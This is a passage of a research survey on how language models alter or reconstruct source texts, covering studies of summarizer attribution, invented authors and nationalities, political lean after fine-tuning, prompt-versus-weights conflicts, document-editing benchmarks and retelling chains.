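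This is good evidence that the model expects stories to have proper endings, but we can learn almost nothing from it about fine-tuning data. The pattern existed before the model had trained on any of these stories, so the expectation came from earlier training. The simulation is more useful as a test of how a model reconstructs a source from an incomplete record. Given only the gist, the model fills in the rest with what usually happens. In a related comparison, adding a story's most surprising phrases to its gist made the rebuilt version more accurate.

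### Tracing a summarizer's words

A summarizer has the article in its input, so its additions can't be failures to recall it. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) offers a way to investigate where each word of a summary came from. It studied versions of BART, a model that predates chat assistants, fine-tuned on two collections of news. XSum pairs BBC articles with very short summaries, and CNN/DM comes from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

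Their method compares four versions of one predictor. All four get the summary as written so far and predict the next token.

| Version | Weights | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pretrained only | None |
| Summarizer without input | Fine-tuned | None |
| Summarizer with partial input | Fine-tuned | Part |
| Full summarizer | Fine-tuned | All |

The full summarizer writes the summary. At each step, the investigator measures how far another version's probabilities $q_i$ are from the full summarizer's probabilities $p_i$:

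$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two versions assign identical probabilities and 2 when no word has a nonzero probability in both. Suppose the full model gives "flowers" a probability of 0.9 and "goat" 0.1. A version that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 is at a distance of 0.2, and one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 is at a distance of 1.6.

Xu and Durrett mapped every choice by its distance from the pretrained language model on one axis and from the summarizer without input on the other. When a choice depended on the article, they used the version with partial input to help find which sentences mattered. The map for XSum divides as follows.

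| Kind of choice | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from summarizer without input | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the article | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 69.6% |
| General language | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Matches only the pretrained prior | Below 0.5 | Above 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Matches only the fine-tuned prior | Above 1.5 | Below 0.5 | 2.1% |

About 8% of choices fall in the gaps between these regions. General language includes function words and predictable names, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

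For the goat story, the map would show whether an expectation of flowers predates fine-tuning. If it does, the pretrained version would write "flowers" at that point without the story.

Many of the 2.1% belonged to stock phrases. About 0.5% of XSum's training summaries begin with a phrase about a "series of letters from African journalists", and the model had learned this phrase along with particular ways of writing sums of money. Xu and Durrett interpret this region as memorized training summaries, which is reasonable if "memorized" refers to the wording. But XSum has about 204,000 training summaries, so the phrase occurs in roughly a thousand of them, and removing any one would make no difference. The model reproduces fixed wording, as the memorization account requires, but it learned that wording from many texts, as it would a schema.

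Choices that matched only the pretrained prior were more common on CNN/DM. After "Danny Welbeck was named man of the", the pretrained model and the full summarizer both predicted "match", while the summarizer without input predicted "year". Xu and Durrett suspected that the pretraining data included some of the test articles. They found 4.46% of the CNN/DM test examples in a public web collection. They couldn't check BART's exact pretraining data, so the overlap supports their suspicion without proving it.

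The map counts an added detail as needing the article even when the detail itself came from the model's weights, which is a serious weakness for studying intrusions. One article described a mountain biker's World Cup win, and the summary called the event the "UCI Mountain Bike World Cup", although "UCI" was not in the text the model received. The model supplied the name from its weights, but it needed the article for the name to be appropriate. Flowers could be classified the same way if the model added them only because the source mentioned a grave. So the 69.6% doesn't measure faithfulness, and the 2.1% may understate what fine-tuning contributed.

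The summarizer without input is also somewhat artificial, because it was only trained to write summaries from an input. As a check, Xu and Durrett fine-tuned another BART model on summaries alone. Its first choice of word matched that of the summarizer without input in 55% of cases. They consider this agreement fairly high, but it leaves the label on any single word doubtful.

The percentages come from one small, older summarizer, so they shouldn't be used as estimates for current assistants. The method requires only the probabilities from each version of a model, with no retraining, so investigators could apply it to any model whose developer has released the weights from before and after post-training.

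### Invented authors

Steen and Markert (2023) compare fine-tuning sets more directly in *Bias in News Summarization*. They made 20 versions of each of 683 news documents by changing people's first names, pronouns and titles. They had several models summarize all 13,660 versions and looked for people who appeared in a summary but not in its source. The models included BART and a similar summarizer, Pegasus, with one copy of each fine-tuned on CNN/DM and another on XSum.

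The summaries sometimes credited an article to someone who hadn't written it. These false authors were CNN contributors such as Bob Greene and David Frum after fine-tuning on CNN/DM, and BBC contributors, above all Farai Sevenzo, after fine-tuning on XSum. BART named Sevenzo 352 times, though fewer than 20 documents, each in 20 near-identical versions, could produce that count. But the pretrained model and the articles were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

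This is the clearest case so far of a model adding fine-tuning material to a text it can see. The added material is the names of particular people, which memorization explains better than a general expectation about authors does. The phrase about letters from African journalists also appeared here, but often as "African-American journalists", so the models didn't always reproduce even a stock phrase exactly.

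Other invented names came from knowledge the models gained in pretraining, rather than from the fine-tuning on news summaries that explains the CNN and BBC contributors. The models often mentioned Mikhail Gorbachev, Boris Yeltsin and other politicians from the period of the articles. Sometimes they restored a name that the researchers had changed or supplied a first name that the article omitted. Llama-2 chat, a general assistant, made mostly this sort of addition, and its most frequent additions included no CNN or BBC contributors.

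### Nationalities guessed from names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied an error that looks much more schema-driven. They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each stating a person's nationality, and swapped in names from other countries. In one paragraph, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara but still described him as a French champion. BART's summary said that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo "to a Japanese father and French mother", although the biography mentioned neither parent. The invented parents make the Japanese name compatible with the French career, much like the links that Bartlett's participants supplied.

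BART fine-tuned on XSum wrongly gave the nationality suggested by a person's name in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. Pegasus copied longer stretches of the article and made fewer of these errors, but it too made the most with Asian names.

Ladhak and colleagues considered whether the models were recalling biographies from pretraining. If so, they argue, the errors should be common for every region, since all the names came from Wikipedia. They also tried names from outside Wikipedia, and the error rates were 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French. This is a strong argument against recall of individual biographies, but it does not rule out the kind of memory Hintzman proposed, in which many stored examples of people with similar names together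 suggest a country.

To find out where the association came from, the researchers had the pretrained models fill in the country in sentences such as "[Name] is a citizen of". BART chose the expected country for 71% of Asian names and 14% of names from the Americas. Countries that BART matched more reliably to people's names also tended to have more errors in the summaries, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

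Fine-tuning BART on CNN/DM or on *New York Times* articles instead of XSum produced fewer errors, but the correlation with the pretrained associations rose to 0.91 and 0.94. The researchers also tried training fewer of the model's weights on XSum.

| Weights trained | All names | Asian names | European names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.87% | 27.10% | 13.08% |
| Small added layers, called adapters | 6.71% | 12.76% | 8.14% |
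| Last layer of the decoder only | 4.55% | 11.58% | 3.04% |

The model with only its last layer trained copied longer passages, which may explain its low error rate. The adapter version copied slightly shorter passages than the fully trained model but made about half as many errors.

This is nearly the reverse of the schema account, in which fine-tuning changes the model's expectations and leaves the influence of the source about the same. Here the expectations came from pretraining and did not change, while fine-tuning changed how often they overrode the article. XSum may encourage this because its summaries often contain information that their articles lack, so a model trained on them learns to add details.

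The study could still have missed an effect of the training community, because it counted an error only when a summary gave the nationality that the name suggested. If training on BBC articles had made the model call more people British regardless of their names, the study would not have counted most of those errors.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) later tried to reduce the errors in *AdvSumm*. They altered the numbers that represent an article inside the model, choosing the small change that would most damage the summary, and trained the model to produce the correct summary anyway. In their tests, BART's error rate fell from 5.61% to 1.76%. A simpler method, which added paraphrased articles to the training data, reduced it only to 3.96%. However, *AdvSumm* also reduced the summaries' word overlap with the reference summaries from 43.5 to 40.0 on a standard scale.

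Asian names still produced the most errors afterwards, at 4.42%. Flan-T5, a model with broader instruction training, had a rate of 0.76% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same XSum data, and the new method barely changed it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the instruction training helped, but the two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't establish that. It shows that fine-tuning data alone doesn't determine how often a model makes this error.

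### Political balance in summaries of opinions

Political opinions are harder to score than the nationality of a name, which a researcher can look up, but they are closer to what the hypothesis is about. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, tested nine models from the BART, GPT-2 and T5 families before and after fine-tuning them to summarize tweets about COVID-19 and elections. They built the test inputs from a different set of political tweets, with 75%, 50% or 25% of the tweets in each input leaning left and the rest leaning right.

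A classifier labelled each sentence of a summary as left- or right-leaning. The bias score simplifies to the left-leaning share of the input minus the left-leaning share of the summary, because the left- and right-leaning shares always add up to 100%. A fair summary scores zero. The shares below for the smaller BART model are calculated from its bias scores.

| Left-leaning share of input | Summary before fine-tuning | Summary after fine-tuning |
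|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 86% |
| 50% | 53% | 76% |
| 25% | 48% | 71% |

The compromise formula fits these averages quite well. From the bottom row to the top, the input rises by 50 points and the summary by 15, both before and after fine-tuning, so the input's weight $w$ is about 0.3 in both cases. The best-fitting prior mean $m$ rises from about 56% left-leaning to about 90%. As the schema account predicts, fine-tuning changed the expectation but not the influence of the source.

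Among the other models, the weight also stayed about the same in the larger BART model, the smallest GPT-2 model and the smallest T5 model, but it fell in four others and rose in the largest T5 model. Huang and colleagues didn't fit this formula. Errors by their classifier would make the input look less influential than it was. The classifier learned from tweets, so it might also label a summary as left-leaning partly because of its style.

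Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generally amplified the models' existing lean. Their results for balanced inputs don't fit that explanation very well. The middle-sized T5 model had the strongest left lean before fine-tuning and almost the weakest afterwards, while the larger BART model started out nearly balanced and ended with the strongest lean. Eight of the nine models moved left after full fine-tuning on the same data, so the data could equally have caused the shift. An investigator could test the two explanations by measuring the lean of the training summaries and then fine-tuning on two sets with opposite leans.

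Training fewer weights often, but not always, reduced the bias. With adapters, the smaller BART model's summaries of balanced inputs were 5 points too far left, compared with 26 after full fine-tuning. In the smallest T5 model, adapters increased the bias from 19 points to 35. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on one topic at a time, the advantage of training fewer weights largely disappeared. They infer that these methods need a variety of topics. Each single-topic set was also smaller than the combined one, so a lack of data could also explain the result.

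Gupta and colleagues also tested political framing, but measured it by counting emotionally charged words. Their method reduced BART's score from 2.09 to 0.92. At the strongest setting, Flan-T5 scored 0.45, but its summaries had lost most of their overlap with the references, so a low score isn't always a good sign. One summary produced with their method said a gunman had wounded three people, which the source article did not mention.

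### What the fine-tuning data covers

The results on names suggest that pretraining sets the direction of errors, but a study of classifiers suggests that the fine-tuning data matters more. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced social biases in pretrained models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks. This did little to make the classifiers less discriminatory. Bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining disparities, although pretraining still contributed.

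The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning data mainly affects what it covers. A classifier's training data contains the labels it has to assign. News summaries contain many examples of how the BBC introduces a columnist, and the summarizers learned to imitate them. The same summaries contain little that would change what a model already associates with a Vietnamese name, so the association survived, and fine-tuning mostly affected how often the model followed it instead of the article.

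For the goat story, this suggests that the number of graves in the fine-tuning stories matters more than the stories' country of origin. A model fine-tuned on English detective stories with hardly any funerals might still add flowers, but it would probably have learned about them in pretraining. To attribute the flowers to the community whose stories were used for fine-tuning, an investigator would need stories from a second community that cover funerals just as often but describe a different custom.

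## Whether a model misreports text it has in front of it

The most serious objection to extending the schema account from people to models is that Bartlett's readers wrote out "War of the Ghosts" from memory, while a model summarizing a document can consult every word of it. If expectations distort a retelling because the reader has forgotten the original, such a model should get the story right.

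The summarizers that credited articles to the wrong BBC contributors show that a model can misreport a text it has in full. But those were small models, and the summaries they were trained on often included details that weren't in the articles. Someone who holds the objection can reply that stronger models read better. To judge that reply, we need to know how the prompt and the weights jointly determine the next word, and how often the weights override the prompt in recent models.

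### How copying and recall compete

Before picking the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Some parts of the network raise the scores of words in the prompt, others raise the scores of words that training has made likely, and these contributions are added together.

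In the earlier invented example, flowers replaced the goat in about 1% of retellings. Recall favored flowers by ln 50, or 3.9, and copying favored the goat by ln 5,000, or 8.5, so the goat led by 4.6. If copying worked at half strength, it would contribute only 4.3. The goat's lead would shrink to about 0.35, and flowers would appear in 41% of retellings, even though the prompt still contained the whole story. Weak copying can therefore cause the kind of error in a model that forgetting causes in people.

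Much of a model's copying from its prompt depends on attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is writing. Feed-forward modules process one position at a time and supply much of what the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments in which models ignored their prompts either because the heads failed to retain the text they attended to or because the feed-forward modules overwrote it with stored knowledge.

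Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied the attention heads of three small open models. Context heads favour the answer in the prompt, and memory heads favour the one in the weights. For a head that pulls toward the prompt's answer with strength $c$ and toward the stored answer with strength $m$, they calculated

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}$$

A pure context head scores 1 and a pure memory head scores −1. The most influential heads often combine both functions, which puts their scores in between. For example, a head with a pull of 3 toward context and 1 toward memory would score 0.5.

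They then disabled the five strongest context heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Before this, the base version of Gemma-3-4B followed a false statement in the prompt 87% of the time. Disabling the heads lowered that rate by 83 percentage points, compared with 41 for Qwen and 31 for Llama. Disabling five random heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect. At least for very short answers, a few heads do much of the copying.

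### When the prompt contradicts what a model learned

Researchers test whether a model relies on the text or on its own knowledge by giving it a false statement about something it may already know. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 quiz questions, each with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. The model either received the document together with the question, or first answered from its own knowledge and was given the document afterwards. In a further prompt for 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

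| Model | Followed the document when shown it at once | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The models often knew too little to contradict the document, answering only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly without it. But this can't explain much of the result, because Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document almost 99% of the time even on the best-known third of the subjects. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time.

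The subject's fame mattered more once a model had given its own answer. Claude then switched to the document's answer for 95% of the least-known subjects and 72% of the best-known. The compromise formula predicts this pattern.

Earlier studies disagreed widely. In one, models kept to the answers they learned in training about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the documents. The first study swapped one name for another, so the rest of each passage still fitted the original name, while the second used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout. This explanation is plausible, but an experiment that uses only one-sentence documents can't test it.

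Pandere and colleagues did vary the wording. In the short version, the model was given a statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball and had to complete a second sentence about which sport he plays. The longer version added that he had entered the NBA and become famous on the court. They tried both on each model before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

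| Model | Followed the brief falsehood, before and after tuning | Followed the longer passage, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68%, then 26% | 98%, then 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65%, then 22% | 100%, then 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87%, then 37% | 100%, then 99% |

Tuning made the models far more likely to reject the brief falsehood, but it hardly changed their response to the longer passage, except in Qwen. Eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after, so tuning mostly changed the strength of existing heads. These results fit poorly with the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's expectations but not the source's influence, because the influence of a brief source seems to be what changed here.

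The brief falsehoods also produced a very different result from Jeripity Venkata's, although Claude and GPT-5.5 saw only one false sentence in that study too. The tuned models here were much smaller, and they completed a sentence instead of answering a question. They also ran without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. That omission is probably not the cause, since *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models made worse use of supplied text with the template in place. Giving both kinds of prompt to the same models would be an easy way to find out whether size or the form of the request matters more.

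### How training can weaken the pull of the prompt

In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues report that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets depend on text the user supplies. They suspect that models learn from this to give the user's words less weight.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, had already followed the process step by step in older models, including Llama 2. Llama 2's rate of following false statements in the prompt rose from 30% to 60% early in instruction tuning, then fell to around 35% while scores on standard tests kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared when the model had to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

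Their explanation depends on two kinds of training example. In one, the prompt supplies a fact the model can't already know, such as which instrument a stranger called Emmy played. In the other, it supplies a fact the model already knows, such as that Einstein played the violin. Suppose the model starts by giving the right answer a probability of 0.05 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein. The losses are 3.0 and 0.5, so training mostly improves the model's use of the prompt. Later, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.8, the losses are 0.02 and 0.22. The Einstein example now has the larger loss, and the model can reduce it by relying on what it already knows.

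To test this, Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of the examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the supplied text. The model's reliance on the prompt then barely fell. Removing examples about countries and capitals, by contrast, did not stop reliance from falling on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't just memorizing facts that contradicted the test. Adding examples with deliberately false passages helped with similar questions but not with the proverb.

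Developers have since put more effort into making models stick to documents, so the fall may not occur in current assistants. But the mechanism could still matter when someone fine-tunes a model on a community's stories. If the training pairs are well-known local tales and their retellings, the model can predict much of each retelling without using the source, and training may teach it to rely on expectation. Strange stories with faithful retellings should teach it to rely on the source. Goyal and colleagues tested short factual answers and sayings, so applying their result to stories is a guess, but it would take little work to check.

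### Why rejecting a falsehood is different

When a model answers that Messi plays football despite the prompt, it uses specific information about Messi, and ignoring the prompt makes its answer true. For the goat story, the model has no information about the particular family, only general expectations about families. Those expectations don't make the goat false, so writing about flowers instead doesn't correct an error.

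The requests also differ in purpose. Someone who asks which sport Messi plays may well want the truth, while someone who asks for a retelling wants to know what happens in the story. A writer can report a claim accurately without believing it, but Pandere and colleagues' prompts don't separate believing from reporting, because either sport completes the sentence.

These tests also reveal little about training communities. People with very different burial customs still agree on which sport Messi plays, so models fine-tuned on their stories should be equally likely to reject the claim that he plays basketball. The tests measure how strongly the prompt influences the output relative to the weights, and the longer passages resemble a story more closely than the shorter ones do. Even small tuned models followed the longer passages at least 88% of the time, which supports the objection.

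### What repeated editing does to documents

A single question about a short passage is an easy test. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduces a much harder one, a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 that uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Every editing task is paired with one that reverses it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per category, then merge the files back into one ledger in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. A program then compares the content of the result with that of the original, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

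The best three of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, finished with 81, 73 and 72 points out of 100, an average loss of about a quarter. Across all 19 models, the average loss was half. Python code was the only domain in which most models kept at least 98 points. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later described the benchmark as a stress test and pointed out that working products add checks that the experiment left out.

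So having the text in the prompt doesn't guarantee accuracy. The model that merges the ledger gets only the split files, not the original, so it can't restore anything the split lost. This makes the chain closer to serial reproduction than to a single retelling with the story in view.

For the schema account, it matters whether the errors lean toward familiar forms. Gemini's losses look more like occasional large drops than the steady drift implied by the compromise formula, which would be about 2% per round trip. In 62% of its runs, no single round trip lost ten points or more, and drops of that size accounted for 86% of all its losses.

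The kind of damage is less clear. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while in the two Claude models deletion accounted for only 22 to 27% of the loss and the rest was present but wrong. Wrong content would support the schema account, but here it includes bad arithmetic, duplicated entries and material in the wrong order. Laban and colleagues labelled some failures "templated completion", which may refer to filling in from a stock pattern. Their published breakdown combines this label with eight others, so its share is unknown.

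They also found that GPT-5.2 did slightly better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. A schema theorist could take this as evidence that familiar forms survive better. But a repetitive document also gives the model more examples to copy from, and code has the further advantage that developers can check it automatically during training.

A direct test would compare the wrong entries with what the same model writes when it has no document. If 230 g of butter keeps turning into 250 g, and 250 g is what the model usually puts in a cake, the model's expectations are the likely cause. If the new amounts are scattered, the errors are just damage. Without such a comparison, DELEGATE-52 is good evidence of unreliable copying but not of reconstruction.

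Errors by later models look even less like reconstruction. *WordEval* (2026), a November benchmark for editing Word documents, classifies 59 incorrect documents that Claude Opus 5 produced. In 39% of them, the requested item was present but had the wrong setting, such as a footnote numbering format, and another 34% had the wrong structure. Only four had mismatched content, and one had a change that nobody requested. *DocOps* (2026), from July, reports that agents lose track of page order, or of objects they should have preserved, while making edits that look fine locally.

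Neither benchmark repeats the 20-step chains, so they don't show how much a current model would lose over 20 steps. Current models probably do better than the April figures suggest. Laban told VentureBeat that scores for OpenAI's GPT models had risen from under 20% to around 70% in 18 months, and that models might soon reach the top of the scale.

### When text in view acts like a weak memory

The objection is right about short documents and answers the model can copy, but it is weaker for long documents. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 documents of different lengths, it scored 97 on the shortest (about 1,000 tokens) and 90 on the longest (about 10,000) after one round trip. After ten, the scores were 91 and 60. Irrelevant files in the prompt also lowered GPT-5.4's final score in the main experiment from 78 to 72. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues found in *Lost-in-the-Later* that models giving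 open-ended answers tended to neglect information that came later in the supplied text.

Repeated editing also makes models less faithful to the source, but varied edits do more harm than repeating the same one. GPT-5.4 scored 87 points after ten round trips of the same edit, but only 67 when the edits varied. The damage also depends heavily on whether the model changes one passage or rewrites the whole document. Laban told VentureBeat that models resort to rewriting entire files when they can't write a program to make the edit. A find-and-replace command leaves the other sentences unchanged, but when the model rewrites the file, recall can compete with copying in every sentence.

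Paraphrase is the condition closest to Bartlett's experiment. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that matched or contradicted what the models had already learned, and varied the task. Contradictions made little difference when a model had to copy out a sentence. When it had to work out an answer that might not appear word for word, every model did worse on the contradictory passages, even with instructions to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on the least plausible of these.

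This fits with Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where models given the same sort of instruction followed the document almost every time, because the answer there was a name they could copy. In a paraphrase, the next word often isn't in the source, so the model has to draw on what it learned in training to find it, and its expectations have more influence on what it writes.

The 31 points may overstate the effect on stories. Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and one of their implausible passages recommended motor oil for toothache, which a model might reject for safety reasons. GPT-4o, used as a grader, marked a faithful answer about the same passage wrong because it repeated the dangerous advice. Anyone who uses a model to count intrusions in retellings should have people check a sample, since the grader may have the same expectations as the writer.

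## Whether unfamiliar stories change more, and where repeated retelling leads

If a model's expectations shape its paraphrases, as the schema account holds, the model should change unfamiliar stories more than familiar ones, and chains of retellings that start from different stories should grow more alike. The memorization account also predicts larger changes to unfamiliar stories. Researchers have run many chains of retellings with language models, but for unfamiliar material they have mostly asked models to write new stories rather than retell existing ones.

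### Whether models blend traditions together

A model might write the same kind of Indian folk tale whichever tradition the prompt names. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) tested this with 54 short texts by Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The prompts concerned classical Tamil poetry, Bengali folk tales, and the Pabuji epic, which singer-priests in Rajasthan perform with a painted scroll. Rathore compared embeddings of the models' texts with those of English versions of the real texts.

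In all six combinations of model and tradition, the outputs were closer to the right tradition than to the other two. Claude's Tamil texts, for instance, had an average similarity of 0.60 to the Tamil poems and 0.41 to the poems from the other two traditions. This is evidence against simple blending, but not against the compromise formula, in which the input still has some weight.

Rathore argues that the models still pulled the traditions partly toward a common story, citing similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 between the average outputs for different traditions. But the study doesn't report the same figure for the real texts, so we can't tell whether the models brought the traditions closer together. Averaging several outputs also tends to raise the similarity, because it cancels their individual peculiarities and leaves what they share.

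The results don't fit a simple effect of familiarity either. Rathore considers the Pabuji epic the least documented of the three traditions online, yet the Rajasthani outputs were the closest to their originals, probably because the prompts mentioned names such as Pabuji and Marwar, which also appear in the real texts. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali lowered the similarity by 0.11 to 0.27. The mismatch of languages could explain this drop, because Rathore compared those outputs with English texts, using an embedding model trained mostly on English.

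Rathore also recounts a much larger study in which Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone settles a minor conflict in a small community by reconnecting with tradition. That plot is a good candidate for the model's prior mean, since the prompts left open what should happen. These results don't show whether the model would force the plot onto a story it was given.

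Proverbs allow a different comparison, because two cultures can teach the same lesson with different images. Arabic speakers say "He who does not know a falcon will roast it", while English speakers say "You never miss the water till the well runs dry". In *Same Lesson, Different Story* (June 2026), Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues had four open models write stories from 414 proverbs across 15 languages. The models wrote one story from the original proverb and another from its counterpart in a different language.

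The lesson usually stayed the same when the language changed, but the characters and events often didn't. Given "More haste, less speed", a model wrote about someone who rushes to a job interview and fails. Given the translated version, it wrote about a café worker who succeeds by staying calm.

In 500 closely matched pairs, 96% differed in which characters acted and 69% in which characters had power. Alshaalan and colleagues picked the pairs partly because the roles had changed, which makes these percentages much less impressive. They also report no comparison with two stories written from the same proverb in the same language, which might easily have different heroes too. Across the whole collection, where this selection isn't a problem, characters who were acted on scored lower on a measure of power after translation, while characters who acted scored about the same.

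### Rarer sources

*Multilingual in Name Only?* (Adeeba, Khan and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to varying how well a model knows its source. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 only a title and asked for a 2,000-word Urdu story in a Pakistani setting. Of the 31 titles, 25 came from fables, English classics and the Urdu literary canon, and the researchers made up the other six. The prompt didn't ask for a retelling, but a model that knew a story by that title could produce one.

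For twelve of the titles, Adeeba and colleagues had another model score how much each new story shared with the original. GPT-5.1 faithfully retold three of the four fables, DeepSeek two and Qwen one. All three models reproduced the whole plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare". Their versions of English classics matched the originals more closely in theme than in plot. GPT-5.1's version of "The Monkey's Paw", for example, scored 0.90 for theme and 0.29 for plot. The 15 stories written from titles in the Urdu canon shared almost nothing with the original plots.

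One of those titles was "The Quilt", from a 1942 story by Ismat Chughtai in which the quilt is a metaphor for hidden lesbian desire. Qwen wrote a story about an actual quilt and used the word 35 times. Adeeba and colleagues infer that when a model doesn't know the source, it builds a story from the literal meaning of the title, and they support this with counts of how often the title recurs.

| Source of the title | Uses of the title per 100 words |
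|---|---|
| Fables | 0.06 |
| Made up by the researchers | 0.30 |
| English classics | 0.45 |
| Urdu canon | 0.58 |

The made-up titles don't fit this explanation, because they have no source and so should be at the bottom of the table, below the Urdu canon. The type of title probably matters too, since a story called "Evening in Swat" can set its scene once, while a story about a quilt has to keep mentioning the quilt. The plot scores are better evidence that output moves from retelling toward invention as the source gets rarer.

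The memorization account would predict this. The models' failure to reproduce a fable about a foolish donkey, which circulates in many versions, further supports it. A general idea of how fables go would help a model as much with the donkey fable as with the tortoise one, but a model can memorize a plot only if it stays the same from one text to the next.

The language of the request may also affect whether a model reproduces a stored story. When Adeeba and colleagues asked for stories in English from seven classic titles, 8 of the 21 results were faithful retellings. Of the nine Urdu stories they scored from English classics, only one was faithful, but those nine covered just three of the titles.

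Some of the material the models invented pointed to other communities. A rickshaw driver mentions a "gas station", though Pakistanis say "petrol pump", and a Muslim character is cremated instead of buried. A village bedroom has yellow wallpaper, which may have come from the title of Charlotte Perkins Gilman's "The Yellow Wallpaper", not from any expectation about bedrooms. The stories were also unusually warm, which fits the trained-style account. At least half of those by GPT-5.1 and Qwen contained no hostile relationship.

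A model can misrepresent a culture in its stories even when it can correctly answer questions about the same details. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people from across India to check 540 stories about their own regions, written by six models. They found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories. They then turned the errors into quiz questions, and the models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. An investigator who wants to rank stories by familiarity should therefore look at both what the model writes unprompted and what it can answer in a quiz.

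Most of these tasks asked models to write something new. Only the Urdu reproductions of fables and classics, and Rathore's simplest prompt, which asked for a story from the Pabuji epic, resemble retelling, and in both cases the model had to recall the story from its weights. None of the experiments put an unfamiliar story in the prompt and measured how it changed. None compared a model before and after fine-tuning either, so none tests what fine-tuning does.

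### Which details survive a chain

The experiments on repetition use retelling, usually with the previous version in the prompt. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) took the texts from five earlier experiments on people and had an early version of ChatGPT shorten each one, then shorten its own summary, for three steps in all.

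ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of detail as people had. It kept more details that fitted gender stereotypes, such as a wife cooking for a dinner party, than details that didn't, such as the same wife going out for drinks. It also kept negative events better than positive ones, and gossip better than facts about the weather. Ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft, mostly became negative.

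That last result fits poorly with the trained-style account, at least in its simplest form, because a model with a mild manner should have made the man helpful. The result also doesn't help to identify a training community, because people in general seem to share these biases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model picked them up from text written by people who had them.

In another of the experiments, which used invented creation myths, ChatGPT preferentially kept a group of details that included biologically impossible ones, such as chin hairs that turn into spiders. People likewise often kept the "something black" in Bartlett's story. Both findings are exceptions to the expectation that ill-fitting details drop out.

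Most of the change happened at the first step, so a single summary would have been enough to find these biases. Because the prompt asked for a shorter story and allowed omissions, the experiment mostly shows what the model leaves out rather than what it adds.

### Estimating where a chain is heading

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains, of 50 steps. They started from 20 human texts of several kinds and used six models. They instructed the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At every step they measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

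They wanted to find attractors, which are states toward which chains move from many different starting points. To estimate one, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

$$\text{end} = I + s \cdot \text{start}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-s$$

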